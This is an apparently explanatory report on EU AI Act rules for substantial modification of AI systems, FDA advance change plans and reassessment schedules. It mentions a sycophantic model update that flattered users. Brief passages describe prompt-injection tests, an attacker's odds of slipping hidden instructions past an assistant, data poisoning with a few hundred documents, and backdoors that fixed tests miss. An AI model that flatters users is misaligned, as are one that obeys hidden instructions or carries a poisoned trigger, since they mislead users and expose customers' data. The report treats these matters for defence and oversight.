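A dealer who fits a much more powerful motor to a lawnmower and sells it would probably meet all three points of the test. According to the law firm Cooley (2022), the 2022 edition also added a section on software with a similar three-point test. Software updates can count as maintenance if they don't affect compliance.

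The Blue Guide allows more room for improvements than the AI Act's wording does. Its second criterion requires a new hazard or a greater risk, whereas under the AI Act compliance can be "affected" for better or worse. For example, the law firm CMS describes a rule on repairs under which a product is not new just because technical progress has made its spare parts perform better, as long as it stays within the use and range of performance that the manufacturer originally planned.

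A substantial modification requires a full new conformity assessment, but under the Blue Guide the provider need not repeat tests or write new documents for aspects that the modification doesn't affect. This helps only if the provider can tell which aspects those are. If the vendor of a hiring system adds a separate program that analyses video, its evidence about access controls probably still holds. If it retrains the ranking model, it would have to repeat every test of the rankings.

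### Four changes to a hiring system

*Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), from the think tank Centre on Regulation in Europe (CERRE), works through a set of hiring examples. A retailer buys a system that ranks applicants for entry-level shop jobs, which the vendor has assessed for that purpose. The retailer's HR department then uses it to judge existing employees for promotion, feeds it attendance records and performance reviews, and adds a feature that scores candidates' videos. CERRE considers this a likely substantial modification if the first assessment did not anticipate it, because both the purpose and the functions have changed. A customer who makes such a change can also become the system's legal provider.

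CERRE then describes four smaller changes and leaves the answers open.

In one case, the retailer still ranks only outside applicants but uses the system for all its vacancies. This change could be called substantial because the vendor assessed the system for entry-level shop jobs, and the Act's definition of intended purpose includes the context and conditions of use in the provider's documents. A model tuned to shop assistants might rank accountants badly. But the system still does the same task, and the law lists recruitment as one use. CERRE thinks a move from one listed use to another can be presumed substantial, but finds expansion within a single use ambiguous. The change is probably substantial here, because the documents named a particular group of jobs. It would not be if the vendor had written "all vacancies" and tested the system on them.

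Routine retraining is the most common case. The HR department periodically retrains the model on the last twelve months of applications. The purpose and the kind of data stay the same, and a vendor can easily plan for this in the first assessment. CERRE recommends that routine changes generally stay outside the definition. The argument against is that retraining can shift performance between groups of people, which an average may hide. Suppose the system judges 90 per cent of 1,000 applicants correctly, both among the 800 who are under 50 and among the 200 who are older. After retraining, it is right for 92.5 per cent of the younger applicants and 80 per cent of the older ones:

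(0.925 × 800 + 0.80 × 200) / 1,000 = 900 / 1,000 = 90 per cent

After retraining, overall accuracy is unchanged, but the error rate for older applicants has doubled. A vendor that planned the retraining and set a limit only on overall accuracy could argue that the change was foreseen, but that would be a poor reading, since CERRE itself notes that changes must stay within the limits of the risk assessment. Without a plan that covers each group, retraining with this result should count as a substantial change.

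A system can also change without any training. The HR department uses the vendor's settings page to change how much each criterion counts towards a candidate's score, and lowers the cut-off for the shortlist. The vendor presumably foresaw that customers would use the page, but that doesn't mean it foresaw every setting. Ten criteria that each take a value from 0 to 10 allow 11¹⁰, or about 26 billion, combinations, and nobody has tested them all. A department that gave heavy weight to unbroken employment, for example, could disadvantage parents who had taken leave. The vendor could mostly settle whether such changes make the system a new one by limiting the page to ranges it has tested. Settings within those ranges would then be foreseen, and any outside them would need a new review.

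In the last change, the vendor replaces the general-purpose model underneath the system with a newer version, and the system's accuracy changes significantly. The model determines nearly everything about how the system ranks people, so the vendor would have a weak case for comparing the new one to a better spare part, which normally does the same job in the same way. Newer models can also lose abilities that older ones had, as Santos de Moura and colleagues found with secure code. Of the four changes, this one has the strongest case for a new assessment, unless the vendor planned for successor models and specified the tests they must pass.

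The provider of a hiring system is the first to judge whether a change is a substantial modification, and deciding that it isn't saves the provider work. *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (2026) turns the EU AI Act's documentation duties into questions for providers, including how they define a relevant change, how they tell it from a minor one, and whether it qualifies as a substantial modification. Written answers would at least give the national authorities that enforce the Act something to check.

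Providers also control the point of comparison. CERRE observes that they can choose strategically how broadly to define the first assessment. A broad assessment requires more testing at the start but leaves fewer later changes unforeseen. *Red Teaming AI Policy* (2025) warns that customers who modify a system might steer it with prompts instead of fine-tuning it, so that they can argue that it has not really changed, even when the effect is the same. This argument ought to fail, because the legal definition depends on the effect of a change and not on the method. It may still succeed in practice, since an edited prompt looks like a much smaller change than new weights.

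### Sameness across versions

The legal test involves an old philosophical problem about how a thing can change and remain the same thing. In the best-known version, sailors replace a ship's planks one by one until none of the originals is left. If a model had to keep identical parts to remain the same model, every retraining would create a new one.

*High-Risk AI Systems and the Problem of Identity* (Ferrario, 2026) applies a different theory, which defines a human-made object by its function and the standards for performing it properly. On this account, an AI system remains the same over time if it keeps the same purpose, the same requirements for proper functioning (its "trustworthiness profile"), and the same degree of meeting them (its "trustworthiness level"). Ferrario argues that the AI Act already works roughly this way. The conformity assessment fixes the purpose and the requirements,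 monitoring tracks whether the system still meets them, and a substantial modification marks the point where the old system ends.

Ferrario's main example is a system that sorts emergency patients into high and low priority. An outbreak of respiratory disease brings in many more older patients, so the provider retrains the model overnight for about a month. The provider also adds fairness constraints and a new kind of explanation, while the hospital's engineers make changes of their own. Accuracy stays stable. The provider insists the system is the same, but many clinicians think it is a different one and want a full reassessment. Unless the provider had settled these changes beforehand, Ferrario largely sides with the clinicians, because the added constraints and explanations altered the list of requirements.

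Ferrario and Hatherley apply the condition on levels to broad steps of performance, so that a system does not become new every time its accuracy falls by a fraction of a point. In their simplest illustration, accuracy above 0.9 is the highest level, and a small fall that stays above 0.9 leaves the level unchanged. They accept that there is no unique method for choosing the measures or the boundaries, so anyone applying the theory must still decide on both.

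Steps also hide changes that matter to users. Ferrario and Hatherley describe a system that advises doctors on whether to treat a stroke patient on site or transfer the patient elsewhere. After an upgrade to the hospitals' scanners, the provider retrains the model. Overall performance improves slightly and the law requires no new assessment, but the system now recommends transfer more often for some elderly patients. Doctors who had learned when to trust it don't know this. The proposed remedy is a second, lower threshold. The provider compares its current measurements with those at launch and tells users about the update if the total difference is too large:

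disclose if |m₁(now) − m₁(launch)| + |m₂(now) − m₂(launch)| + … > ε

Each m is one measured quality, such as accuracy, and ε is a limit that the provider sets. In the retraining example, overall accuracy stays at 0.90 and accuracy for older applicants falls from 0.90 to 0.80, so the total difference is 0.10. With ε at 0.05, the vendor would have to tell the retailer. If the vendor measured only overall accuracy, the total difference would be zero. The researchers have not tried the rule in a hospital, but it fills a gap, because the Act's test has only two outcomes and many important changes fall below its threshold.

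It can also be unclear whether two copies that exist at the same time count as the same system. In another of Ferrario's cases, a vendor offers two border-control systems for two airports. The systems have the same purpose and accuracy, but one runs faster and costs far more, and officials and the vendor disagree about whether they are different products. Ferrario argues that the Act has no test of its own for this and mostly leaves the matter to other rules. This gap matters when someone uses evidence about one copy to vouch for another. The provider of the emergency system sold it to twelve institutions, and if each one's engineers adjust their own copy, a test at one hospital may be weak evidence about the other eleven.

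### Systems without a first assessment

The legal test compares a changed system with the one that the provider assessed. A general-purpose system, such as a chat assistant built on a large language model, usually has no conformity assessment because nobody sells it for a high-risk purpose. Without an assessment, a change to the system can't be "unforeseen" in the legal sense, however much its behaviour shifts.

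If somebody changes the purpose of an AI system so that it becomes high-risk, the high-risk requirements begin to apply. This rule works when the change is deliberate, as in CERRE's example of a company that connects a general-purpose system to a program that filters job applicants, which plainly creates a high-risk system. In another of CERRE's examples, a company gives all its employees a general assistant, and people in HR begin using it to summarise CVs, then to compare candidates systematically, so there may be no particular day on which the purpose changed. The same could happen to the ticket assistant if a manager began asking it which support workers handled complaints best and used the answers to decide promotions.

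A low threshold would turn many ordinary employers into providers of high-risk systems, with all the duties that involves, while a high one would let unassessed software influence who gets a job. Systems that plan and act by themselves make the problem harder, because they might take up a high-risk task within a broader assignment though nobody chose that purpose.

Even when every system has been assessed, comparing each one with its own assessment can miss changes that pass between systems. CERRE describes a hospital where one system estimates the risk of surgery and another uses that estimate to set the sensitivity of its ward alarms. The risk system's provider recalibrates it on newer patients, as its plan allows. The alarm system now receives scores that mean something slightly different from those in its tests. It may therefore miss patients whose condition is getting worse, even though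 neither system, judged alone, has been substantially modified.

### Proposals for a clearer line

Daniel Schnurr, the information systems professor who wrote the CERRE paper, suggests that the Commission's guidelines combine several aids. The first is a set of criteria: a change is likely to affect compliance if it adds functions that bring new or greater risks, if it significantly alters how well the system does its job, or if it significantly alters qualities such as bias and robustness. Schnurr would add a typology of changes by layer, which helps a provider to look beyond the model:

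| Layer | Changes that may affect compliance |
|---|---|
| Model | Fine-tuning on different data, training on new human feedback, adding images or sound |
| System | New tools, new data sources, prompts that unlock new capabilities |
| Safeguards | Different input or output filters, changed safety thresholds |
| Organisation | Changes to human oversight or to responsibility for monitoring |

The remaining aid is a pair of lists, one of changes that usually count as substantial and one of changes that usually don't. European guidance on medical device software offers such examples with a flowchart, and the draft guidance on the Cyber Resilience Act has worked examples of both kinds. Lists are quick to use, but they sort changes by type, and in fine-tuning experiments the same type of change had very different effects. A change on the second list should therefore only be presumed not to be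 substantial, and a bad test result should overturn that presumption.

A numerical threshold would be easier to apply than any of these. Schnurr accepts quantitative thresholds where they are feasible, but not if they interfere with technological neutrality, the principle that a law should not favour one technique over another. Rigid criteria may also become outdated as the technology changes. These objections are stronger against thresholds based on the method, such as the amount of computing used for retraining, than against thresholds based on results. For example, a limit on the error rate for each group of applicants applies equally to a new model, a new prompt and a new setting. The limit would still have to vary by sector, since an error rate that is tolerable in shortlisting applicants is not tolerable in stroke care.

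Schnurr also warns against a definition so broad that companies stop improving their systems. Small updates can add up, however. If each of twelve monthly updates lowers accuracy by half a percentage point, each looks minor, but the system ends the year six points less accurate. Schnurr suggests that the Commission consider periodically checking whether a series of minor updates amounts to a substantial modification, and weigh the benefit against the extra work. CERRE's series had support or input from members including Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft, which would gain from a narrow definition, though the paper states that the views are the author's alone. The periodic check would benefit these companies the least of the paper's recommendations, and it is the best fit for systems with frequent updates.

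### Dates and guidelines

The requirements for high-risk systems were due to apply from 2 August 2026. An amending regulation postponed them because standards and national authorities were not ready. It entered into force on 27 July 2026, as National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports. The dates in the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) are now:

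| Systems | Requirements apply from |
|---|---|
| Listed sensitive purposes, including hiring | 2 December 2027 |
| AI in regulated products, such as medical devices | 2 August 2028 |

Systems already on the market before these dates are exempt until somebody significantly changes their design. Those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. Under Recital 177 of the Act, a significant change is equivalent in substance to a substantial modification. This test is hard to apply to older systems, because a substantial modification is one that the first conformity assessment did not foresee, and an older system may never have had such an assessment.

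The exemption also gives vendors a reason to release a hiring system before December 2027 and then avoid any change that might look significant, including improvements. Once a vendor has lawfully supplied one unit, it can keep supplying others of the "same type and model" under the exemption, as long as the design stays the same. But if each customer configures and retrains the program, it is unclear when two copies share a design.

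Under *Article 96* of the EU AI Act, the Commission must publish guidelines on substantial modification, but the article sets no deadline for them. The amending regulation added a deadline of 1 August 2027 for another set of guidelines, on the overlap with product law. In January 2026 the Commission planned to develop its guidance during the year, according to Interoperable Europe's *Guidelines for implementing the AI Act* (2026). The draft guidelines on which systems are high-risk came out on 19 May, after a February deadline had passed, as Duball reports in *European Commission delivers draft high-risk AI guidelines after delays*. *Supporting the implementation of the AI Act with clear guidelines*, from the European Office of Cyprus, reproduces a list of planned documents that includes the guidelines on substantial modification, but no draft of them seems to have appeared by early December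 2026. Providers of hiring systems have about a year left to write the first assessments that will determine which later changes count as foreseen, and they don't yet know how the Commission will interpret "affected".

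## Approving a range of changes in advance

A provider that foresees changes to an AI system can often avoid reassessing it as if it were new by having an advance change plan approved before release. The plan lists the changes the provider may make later and the tests each must pass. The approver only has to judge whether those tests would catch a bad result, not predict how retraining will alter the model, which nobody can do reliably.

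The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, has the most developed scheme. *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices*, by the Congressional Research Service, explains that FDA evaluates a device at one point in time and expects it to stay largely unchanged. A manufacturer that wanted to improve a model with new data generally had to file a new submission for each significant change. In 2019, FDA proposed approving planned changes in advance, through what it calls predetermined change control plans. Congress wrote these plans into law in December 2022, and FDA issued its current guidance on them in August 2025 (Brown and Szewczyk 2025, *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*).

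### The three parts of an FDA plan

FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) gives the fullest account of the scheme, and the 2025 version keeps the same three parts. The guidance is based on binding law but is not itself binding.

The description of modifications lists each planned change and the reason for it. FDA wants a limited number of specific changes that the manufacturer can test. The manufacturer also states how often it expects to update the device, whether a person or a program will apply the updates, and whether every hospital will get the same updates.

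The modification protocol explains how the manufacturer will make and test each change:

- **Data.** Where new data will come from, and how the manufacturer will keep test data away from the people who develop the model.
- **Retraining.** Which parts of the software may change, and what triggers retraining, such as a set amount of new data or a drift in the data.
- **Evaluation.** What the manufacturer will measure, and the pass marks, fixed in advance.
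- **Release.** How users will learn about the update, how the manufacturer will monitor it, and whether there are criteria for going back to an earlier version.

If an update misses its pass mark, the manufacturer records the failure and doesn't release the update. The manufacturer may repeat the test only if it traces the failure to something unrelated to the plan. This makes sense when a scanner was broken, for example, but the manufacturer also has a motive to find such a cause.

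The FDA recommends comparing each new version with both the original device and the latest version. If each version only had to stay within 2 points of the one before, five updates could take a device from 90 to 80 per cent accuracy without a failed test. Requiring each version to stay within 2 points of the original as well would stop the decline at 88. Statisticians call this gradual loss bio-creep. Feng, Emerson and Simon (2019), in *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device*, warn that simple approval policies may not guarantee a limit on errors. They designed policies that do, but these assume that the patients and the source of the data stay the same.

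In the impact assessment, the manufacturer has to weigh the benefits and risks of each change and discuss how the changes affect one another and what happens once all of them are made. OpenAI's sycophantic GPT-4o update shows why the combined effect matters, since each of its changes had looked beneficial on its own.

### Changes inside and outside a plan

A plan cannot change what a device is for. It can cover better performance through retraining, new sources of the same kind of input, a few new inputs such as the patient's age, and use in a particular group within the patients that FDA originally accepted. FDA illustrates the boundary with invented devices:

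| Device | Inside its plan | Outside its plan |
|---|---|---|
| Intensive care monitor that detects when a patient becomes unstable | Retraining that reduces false alarms and keeps detection within a set margin | A new claim to predict instability before it starts |
| Software that analyses photographs of skin lesions | Two more smartphones whose cameras meet the plan's specifications | A heat-sensing camera, or a version for patients instead of doctors |
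| Software that finds misplaced feeding tubes on X-rays | Better detection, and more types of X-ray machine | Detecting a collapsed lung |
| Software that recommends ventilator settings | Retraining for patients with a particular condition | The same retraining, but with a different method of establishing the right answer |

In the monitor example, the manufacturer retrained the model as planned and noticed that the model had gained a useful ability. That ability is still outside the plan because the protocol had no method for testing predictions about the future. In the ventilator example, the manufacturer needs a new submission even though the plan allowed the change, because it couldn't follow the protocol.

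Departing from a plan generally makes a device "adulterated and misbranded" under US law, and FDA can respond with seizure or an injunction. Changing the plan usually requires a new submission. FDA will consider plans for devices that update themselves, and suggests that manufacturers limit what the automatic updates can do. *Regulatory and scientific frameworks for AI-driven biosensor technologies in antimicrobial resistance monitoring* cautions that a plan does not give blanket permission for autonomous learning or unrestricted replacement of the model.

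### Few plans so far

Few manufacturers have used the scheme. Dabek, Bourgeois and colleagues (2026), in *Use and public reporting of predetermined change control plans*, looked at 794 AI devices that FDA authorised from 2023 to 2025. Only 43 (5.4 per cent) had a plan, as Eglovitch (2026) reports in *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices*. Dabek and colleagues call this a possible missed opportunity and say the barriers have not yet been identified. One plausible reason is that many manufacturers don't intend to update their models. *AEGIS*, a proposal for monitoring medical AI, notes that manufacturers' devices are generally locked after authorisation.

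The number of AI devices with predetermined change control plans is growing, at least in radiology. *Evaluating Transparency of Predetermined Change Control Plans in FDA-Cleared Radiology AI Devices*, a review of FDA records up to April 2026, found 34 radiology AI devices with such plans, 22 of them from 2025. Most of the planned changes concerned retraining, compatibility with more equipment and improvements to the algorithm.

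Outsiders can see only part of these plans. In the sample that Dabek and colleagues studied, 72 per cent of the public records covered the list of changes, the protocol, the impact assessment and the method of notifying users. In the radiology review, public documents scored an average of 5 on an eight-point scale. None of the public summaries described continuous performance monitoring or a level of drift that would trigger retraining. FDA lets manufacturers withhold trade secrets, so it may have seen more than the public has, but a hospital that relies on the summary can't tell whether anyone is watching for drift.

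Fibresolve is software that helps doctors diagnose a form of lung scarring from CT scans. Its developers describe an update to it in *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System* (Tahamtani-Omran, Kalra and colleagues, 2026), one of the few published accounts of a real update. The first version used only the scan. The second added another type of neural network and also used the patient's age, sex and a measure of lung capacity. The developers tested both versions on the same 300 patients, 83 of whom had the disease. The old version identified 41.0 per cent of those 83 and the new one 44.6 per cent. The new version was also slightly better at ruling the disease out.

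The update passed, but the plan would have allowed a worse result. The developers only had to show that the new version was less than 10 percentage points worse than the old one. They based that margin on the lower end of the statistical uncertainty around the first version's performance, so a less precise first measurement would have allowed a larger loss. To protect patients, greater uncertainty should lead to a stricter limit.

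### The AI Act's exception for systems that go on learning

The counterpart in the EU's AI Act is the second paragraph of Article 43(4), which exempts changes to a learning system or its performance that the provider determined in advance and documented.

Suppose a hiring system adjusts its weights whenever a recruiter invites or rejects a candidate. It has no monthly release to test, so the provider needs limits that a program can enforce while the system runs. Each night, the program could have the system rank the same 1,000 old applications, check the error rate for each age group, and restore the previous day's weights if any group's rate had risen by more than a set amount. The provider would need to describe this arrangement in the first assessment.

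The Act is much vaguer than FDA about what such a plan must contain. *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act* points out that the Act does not specify in how much detail providers must define the range of permitted changes. FDA also reviews every plan before it takes effect, whereas under the Act some providers, such as those of hiring systems, carry out their own conformity assessments and do not have to show the range to an outsider.

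In December 2025, the European Commission proposed adding advance plans to the medical device rules themselves. The proposal was still in the legislative process in August 2026. Freyer, Cobbaert and colleagues (2026), in *The proposed reform of the Medical Device Regulation*, welcome the idea but argue that it helps only with changes a manufacturer can anticipate. A diagnostic model that keeps learning from new patients, or an agent that consults a database that other people update, may change in ways the plan does not list. They also note that in the US, how much freedom a plan gives in practice depends on what the regulator will accept.

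### A plan for the ticket assistant

No law requires the company to write a plan for its ticket assistant, but the format is useful anyway. The head of support and the security manager could approve this one before launch:

| Part | Rule |
|---|---|
| Permitted change | Fine-tuning the pinned version of the supplier's model, with the same training settings as at launch |
| Permitted data | 2,000 to 4,000 tickets from the past 12 months, in languages and about product lines that the launch tests covered; only summaries that employees wrote |
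| Data checks | Remove names and addresses; have a person review any unusual phrase that occurs in more than 20 tickets |
| Frequency | At most once a month, with no other change to the assistant in the same week |
| Tests | 500 tickets that never enter the training data: 300 ordinary ones, 100 that mention a fire, an injury or another danger, and 100 that contain hidden instructions |
| Thresholds | Reports all 100 dangers; follows none of the hidden instructions; reveals no other customer's data; gets at most 6 fewer ordinary tickets right than the launch version or the current version |
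| Rollback | If the assistant omits a danger in live use, run that ticket through the previous version; if the previous version reports the danger, restore it within four hours and stop updates until somebody finds the cause |

The numbers are illustrative, and 100 tickets are too few to detect a rare failure. The rollback rule works only if the supplier agrees to keep old versions.

In March the company fine-tunes the model on 2,600 recent tickets about kettles and toasters. The new version reports all 100 dangers and passes the other safety tests. It summarises 279 of the 300 ordinary tickets correctly, compared with 282 for the launch version and 283 for February's. The company releases it without further approval.

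April's version gets 275 right. That is only 4 fewer than March's version, but 7 fewer than the launch version, so the company keeps March's version.

In May the company starts selling electric scooters, and 400 of the new training tickets are about them. The resulting version passes every test, but it falls outside the plan. None of the 500 test tickets mentions a scooter, so the results don't show that the assistant would report a battery that smokes while charging. The company has to write scooter tests, assess the assistant with them, and have the revised plan approved. It could drop the 400 tickets and release an update under the old plan, but the assistant would still have to summarise customers' tickets about scooters. The plan limits the changes the company makes, but it can't stop drift in what customers write about.

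### Plans that permit too much

A provider that writes its own plan can make it very loose. A hiring vendor could promise to retrain "on relevant data, as needed" and keep overall accuracy above 80 per cent. If the system starts at 95 per cent, this plan would allow almost any update, including one that triples the error rate. It would also allow the system to get much worse for older applicants, as long as overall accuracy stayed above 80 per cent.

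Usually, someone independent reviews the plan first. FDA expects the plan to list specific changes, each with a test, and expects more testing for a broader plan. If problems with the plan remain, the manufacturer can withdraw it, and FDA may authorise the device without it. Many devices reach the US market because they are substantially equivalent to an existing one. To stop loose plans from lowering the standard for competitors, FDA requires a new device to match the version of the existing device from before any changes under its plan.

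This is a good answer for the US, although outside review doesn't guarantee a narrow range, since FDA authorised the plan that included Fibresolve's ten-point margin. The answer is much weaker for an EU hiring system, whose provider may be the only one to read the plan before release. National authorities can examine the documents later, but by then the system may have been ranking applicants for a year. The Commission could close much of this gap by asking in its guidelines for limits for each affected group and a comparison with the first version. The ticket company's plan has a similar weakness, since the managers who approve it also want the updates. A business customer could ask to read it before signing a contract.

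### Attackers and fixed thresholds

A pass mark describes how often a system fails on a sample of inputs, but an attacker goes looking for the inputs on which it fails. Suppose that one in every thousand ways of hiding an instruction in a complaint gets past the assistant. The company's 100 test attempts would probably find nothing:

chance that all 100 tests pass = 0.999¹⁰⁰ ≈ 90 per cent

An attacker who sends 3,000 different complaints has about a 95 per cent chance of succeeding at least once. An attacker who learns from each failure will need far fewer. Backdoors are even harder to detect with a fixed test.

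Limits on error are hard to guarantee when the data change, even without an attacker. *Learning how to approve updates to machine learning algorithms in non-stationary settings* (2020) argues that methods for this problem are too conservative to be practical over realistic periods, and that they limit errors only relative to the best available sequence of updates, which could itself be poor.

But a plan can include more than pass marks. FDA asks manufacturers how they will prevent and detect malicious additions to their data or deletions from it, and which cybersecurity checks they will run on each update. The ticket company's plan has a similar check for repeated phrases, and its limit of 20 is well below the 250 poisoned documents that worked in the experiments by Souly and colleagues. The company could also replace some of the hidden instructions every month with newly discovered ones,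 and suspend the plan when researchers publish a new kind of attack. The most useful addition would be to limit what a successful attack can achieve, for example by never letting the assistant issue refunds.

These measures help, but the objection is still mostly right. Meeting the thresholds is reasonable evidence that an update has not introduced ordinary mistakes, but weak evidence that the system is secure. Any test has this weakness, including a full reassessment after every update, so it is a reason to add other safeguards, not to prefer case-by-case approval.

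### Systems that use each other's output

An update can follow its plan and still cause problems in another system, as with the surgical risk scores and ward alarms in CERRE's hospital. The alarms sound sooner for patients whom the risk system classes as high-risk. Two more systems in the same chain suggest anaesthetic doses, more cautiously for high-risk patients, and help allocate beds, partly based on the ward system's warnings. Each of the four systems comes from a different vendor.

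In CERRE's example, the update makes the risk scores more accurate for elderly patients. Suppose the hospital treats anyone with a predicted risk of at least 10 per cent as high-risk, and the old version gave many elderly patients 12 per cent when the true figure was 8. The new version corrects this, so these patients move to the low-risk class and the ward system waits longer before it raises an alarm for them. The ward system's vendor chose the alarm levels using the old scores, when the low-risk class contained fewer frail people. If the alarm comes too late, the bed system might also move a patient out of intensive care too early. The risk vendor's tests would show only that the scores had become more accurate.

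The simplest remedy is to check who an update would affect before it goes live. FDA's questions for manufacturers include whether a device's output affects other equipment and whether they will rerun earlier patients' data through the updated model. The risk vendor could rerun the data of the last 1,000 patients. If 40 of them changed class, it could send the anonymised cases to the hospital, and the vendors of the other three systems could test their software on them. The plan could set a limit on how many patients may change class before the vendor has to give notice.

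This works only if the vendors know about one another. The hospital connected the four systems, so it may be the only party that knows which scores go where. CERRE finds that the AI Act gives little guidance on how companies should notify each other about modifications.

The ticket company has the same problem on a smaller scale, because another program sorts tickets by the assistant's urgency rating. Suppose the launch version rated 10 per cent of the test tickets as urgent and a new version rates 18 per cent as urgent. The new ratings may well be more accurate, but the night shift can't answer that many urgent tickets. The plan could require the company to warn the support teams before releasing any version that changes the share by more than 2 percentage points.

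## Reassessment by calendar, by event and by continuous measurement

An advance change plan covers the updates a company makes on purpose. It doesn't help when a supplier swaps its model without notice, when customers start writing about a new kind of product, or when attackers learn a new technique. The company discovers such changes only by checking the system again, so it needs a rule for when to check.

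### Three schedules

Reassessment by calendar takes place at fixed intervals, such as every January. Reassessment by event follows something on an agreed list, such as a new model version, a new tool or a security incident. In continuous assessment, a program measures the running system again and again and compares the results with fixed thresholds. The ticket assistant shows how differently the three perform:

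| What happens | Review every January | Review after listed events | Continuous measurement |
|---|---|---|---|
| The company fine-tunes the model in March | Ten months late | On time | Only after release |
| The supplier swaps the model silently | Up to a year late | Missed, because nobody sees the event | Noticed if a measured quality changes |
| Customers start asking about scooters in May | Eight months late | On time if product launches are on the list | Noticed if the program tracks the subjects of tickets |
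| Researchers publish a new way to hide instructions | Up to a year late | On time if somebody follows the research | Missed |
| A manager makes twenty small prompt edits | Late, but the reviewer sees the combined result | Missed if each edit is too small to count | Noticed if a measured quality changes |

A yearly review of a system that changes monthly examines one version in twelve. A fault that appears at a random moment lasts six months on average before the next review. Monthly reviews would cut that to about two weeks, at twelve times the cost. The advantage of scheduled reviews is that they don't depend on anyone noticing a problem first. A reviewer may find changes that would not have set off an alarm, such as that the supplier no longer keeps old versions or that the employee who wrote the training summaries has left.

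Event-based reassessment focuses effort on what has changed, but someone has to recognise the event. A rule requiring a full review after major updates would probably not have covered OpenAI's sycophantic GPT-4o update, which looked minor. Drift is even harder to recognise because it happens gradually.

Continuous measurement can detect a change whatever its cause. If the assistant starts to reveal addresses, the leak rate rises whether or not the supplier or the company changed anything. But a program measures only what somebody chose to measure, and OpenAI had no measure of sycophancy in its launch review. Live measurement is also limited to the tickets that come in. If no customer reports a fire in March, the company needs its fixed set of test tickets to find out whether the assistant has stopped mentioning fires. ETSI's baseline standard for AI recommends monitoring but doesn't require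 it.

### Evidence with a validity period

These schedules usually apply to a system as a whole. Srivastava (2026), in *R-BED*, a framework from November, attaches dates and conditions to each piece of evidence instead. A test result supports a claim only for the configuration that the tester examined, and only for a while. For each result that an approval relies on, the organisation keeps a record of:

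- the claim, such as "the assistant doesn't reveal other customers' data"
- the exact configuration at the time, including the model, prompt, tools, permissions and documents
- a date by which somebody must review the result and, where needed, a hard expiry date
- the components that the result depends on, and how critical each one is
- the events that would invalidate the result, and the reassessment that must then follow

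The organisation reviews a result when its period ends or when one of those components changes, whichever comes first. Srivastava's default rules for changes depend on the size of the change and the importance of the component:

| Importance of the component to the result | Patch | Minor change | Major change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critical | Review | Retest | Invalid |
| Relevant | No effect | Review | Retest |
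| Peripheral | No effect | No effect | Review |

"Review" means a person confirms that the result still holds. "Retest" means nobody may use the result for a new decision until the organisation repeats the test, although the result can still support the existing approval until a stated deadline. If a result becomes invalid, the claim it supported goes back to "unresolved", and whoever approved the system must reconsider the approval.

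Suppose the assistant's leak test depends critically on the supplier's model and only peripherally on the screen that displays the summaries. A major new model invalidates the test, while a redesigned screen calls for a review at most. A test of the login page remains valid after a model change because it doesn't depend on the model. Approvals also can't outlast their evidence, so if the company approves the assistant until December but the leak test expires in September, it has to move the approval's end date up to September.

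This is a sensible way to organise records, and it gives a definite answer about which old results still count. Its weak point is that somebody has to choose a column of the table before anyone has tested the change, as with ETSI's "major" updates. A prompt edit asking for friendlier summaries looks like a patch, and if the company listed the prompt as merely relevant to the leak test, the table would give "no effect". The company could treat the weights and the prompt as critical to every test of behaviour, and count any change to either as major. It would then retest more often than Srivastava's defaults suggest, but the fine-tuning experiments justify the extra testing.

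Srivastava also leaves out the build-up of many patches and advises organisations to set their own limit on it. One usefully strict default requires a retest after any change larger than a patch if a record declares no dependencies, so nobody gains by leaving the dependency list blank. Srivastava illustrates the framework only with an invented refund agent and does not claim that it improves decisions.

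In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) apply a similar idea to outside audits of the companies that build the most capable models. An audit conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks, so they want auditors to check each claim about as often as its subject changes. Governance and safety culture change slowly and need a deep assessment once or twice a year. Training runs, releases and incidents can each trigger a review. Configuration, drift and the behaviour users see need constant automated monitoring.

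The ticket company could divide up its own checks in the same way:

| Element | How often it changes | Check |
|---|---|---|
| Supplier contract, responsibilities, staff training | About once a year | Annual review |
| Supplier's model, fine-tuned weights, tools | Monthly or a few times a year | All 500 test tickets before each release |
| System prompt | Whenever the summaries disappoint | A shorter automated test at each edit |
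| Retrieval store, incoming tickets | Daily | Automated measurement, daily or weekly |

Brundage and colleagues add that how often an item is reassessed should depend on its effect on risk as well as on how fast it changes. For example, the contract clause under which the supplier keeps old versions may change only once in three years, but without it the company can't roll back a bad update.

Brundage and colleagues also propose "live certification". Each certificate would list its conditions, such as the model version and the safety settings, and an auditor would flag or downgrade it when one of them changed materially. Aviation and information security already have variants of this, but they acknowledge that nobody has agreed on what counts as a material change for AI. If a system changed monthly and each update suspended its certificate for five working days of tests, the company would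 spend 60 working days a year, nearly a quarter of the total, without a valid one. The company can avoid this by testing updates before release, but not when a supplier makes the change without telling anyone.

### ETSI's method for continuous assessment

ETSI's *Continuous Auditing Based Conformity Assessment for AI-enabled systems* (TS 104 008, January 2026) describes a method for the automated part of this work. The method applies to any requirement that an organisation can measure, so it covers quality and fairness as well as security. ETSI presents it as support for the AI Act's rules on post-market monitoring, which require the provider of a high-risk system to keep monitoring it after sale. The Act doesn't prescribe the method, but ETSI expects future European standards to call for something like it.

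The method has five steps:

1. In scoping, the organisation collects every requirement that applies to the system, from laws and standards to contracts and its own policies. Where they conflict, law comes first, then harmonised European standards, then industry practice and internal policy.
2. It turns the requirements into numbers. It names the quality at stake, such as privacy, and the risks to it, then writes a requirement for each risk. Each requirement gets at least one metric, a method of measurement and a stated frequency. The organisation must justify any pass mark by the system's use.
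3. A program gathers evidence, such as logs, model weights and samples of output, and calculates the metrics.
4. The program compares the metrics with the thresholds and writes a report that links each result to its requirement. If the results are good enough, the system gains or keeps its conformity status. If not, the organisation or its assessor revokes or adjusts the status.
5. Somebody corrects the fault, and the next round of measurements shows whether the correction worked.

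The second step produces a file that staff can read and that also configures the measuring program, so the check is unlikely to diverge from the written rule. A new round can begin on a set date, after an update, or in response to a warning sign such as drift. One always begins when a new model is deployed. ETSI's "continuous" assessment therefore combines all three schedules.

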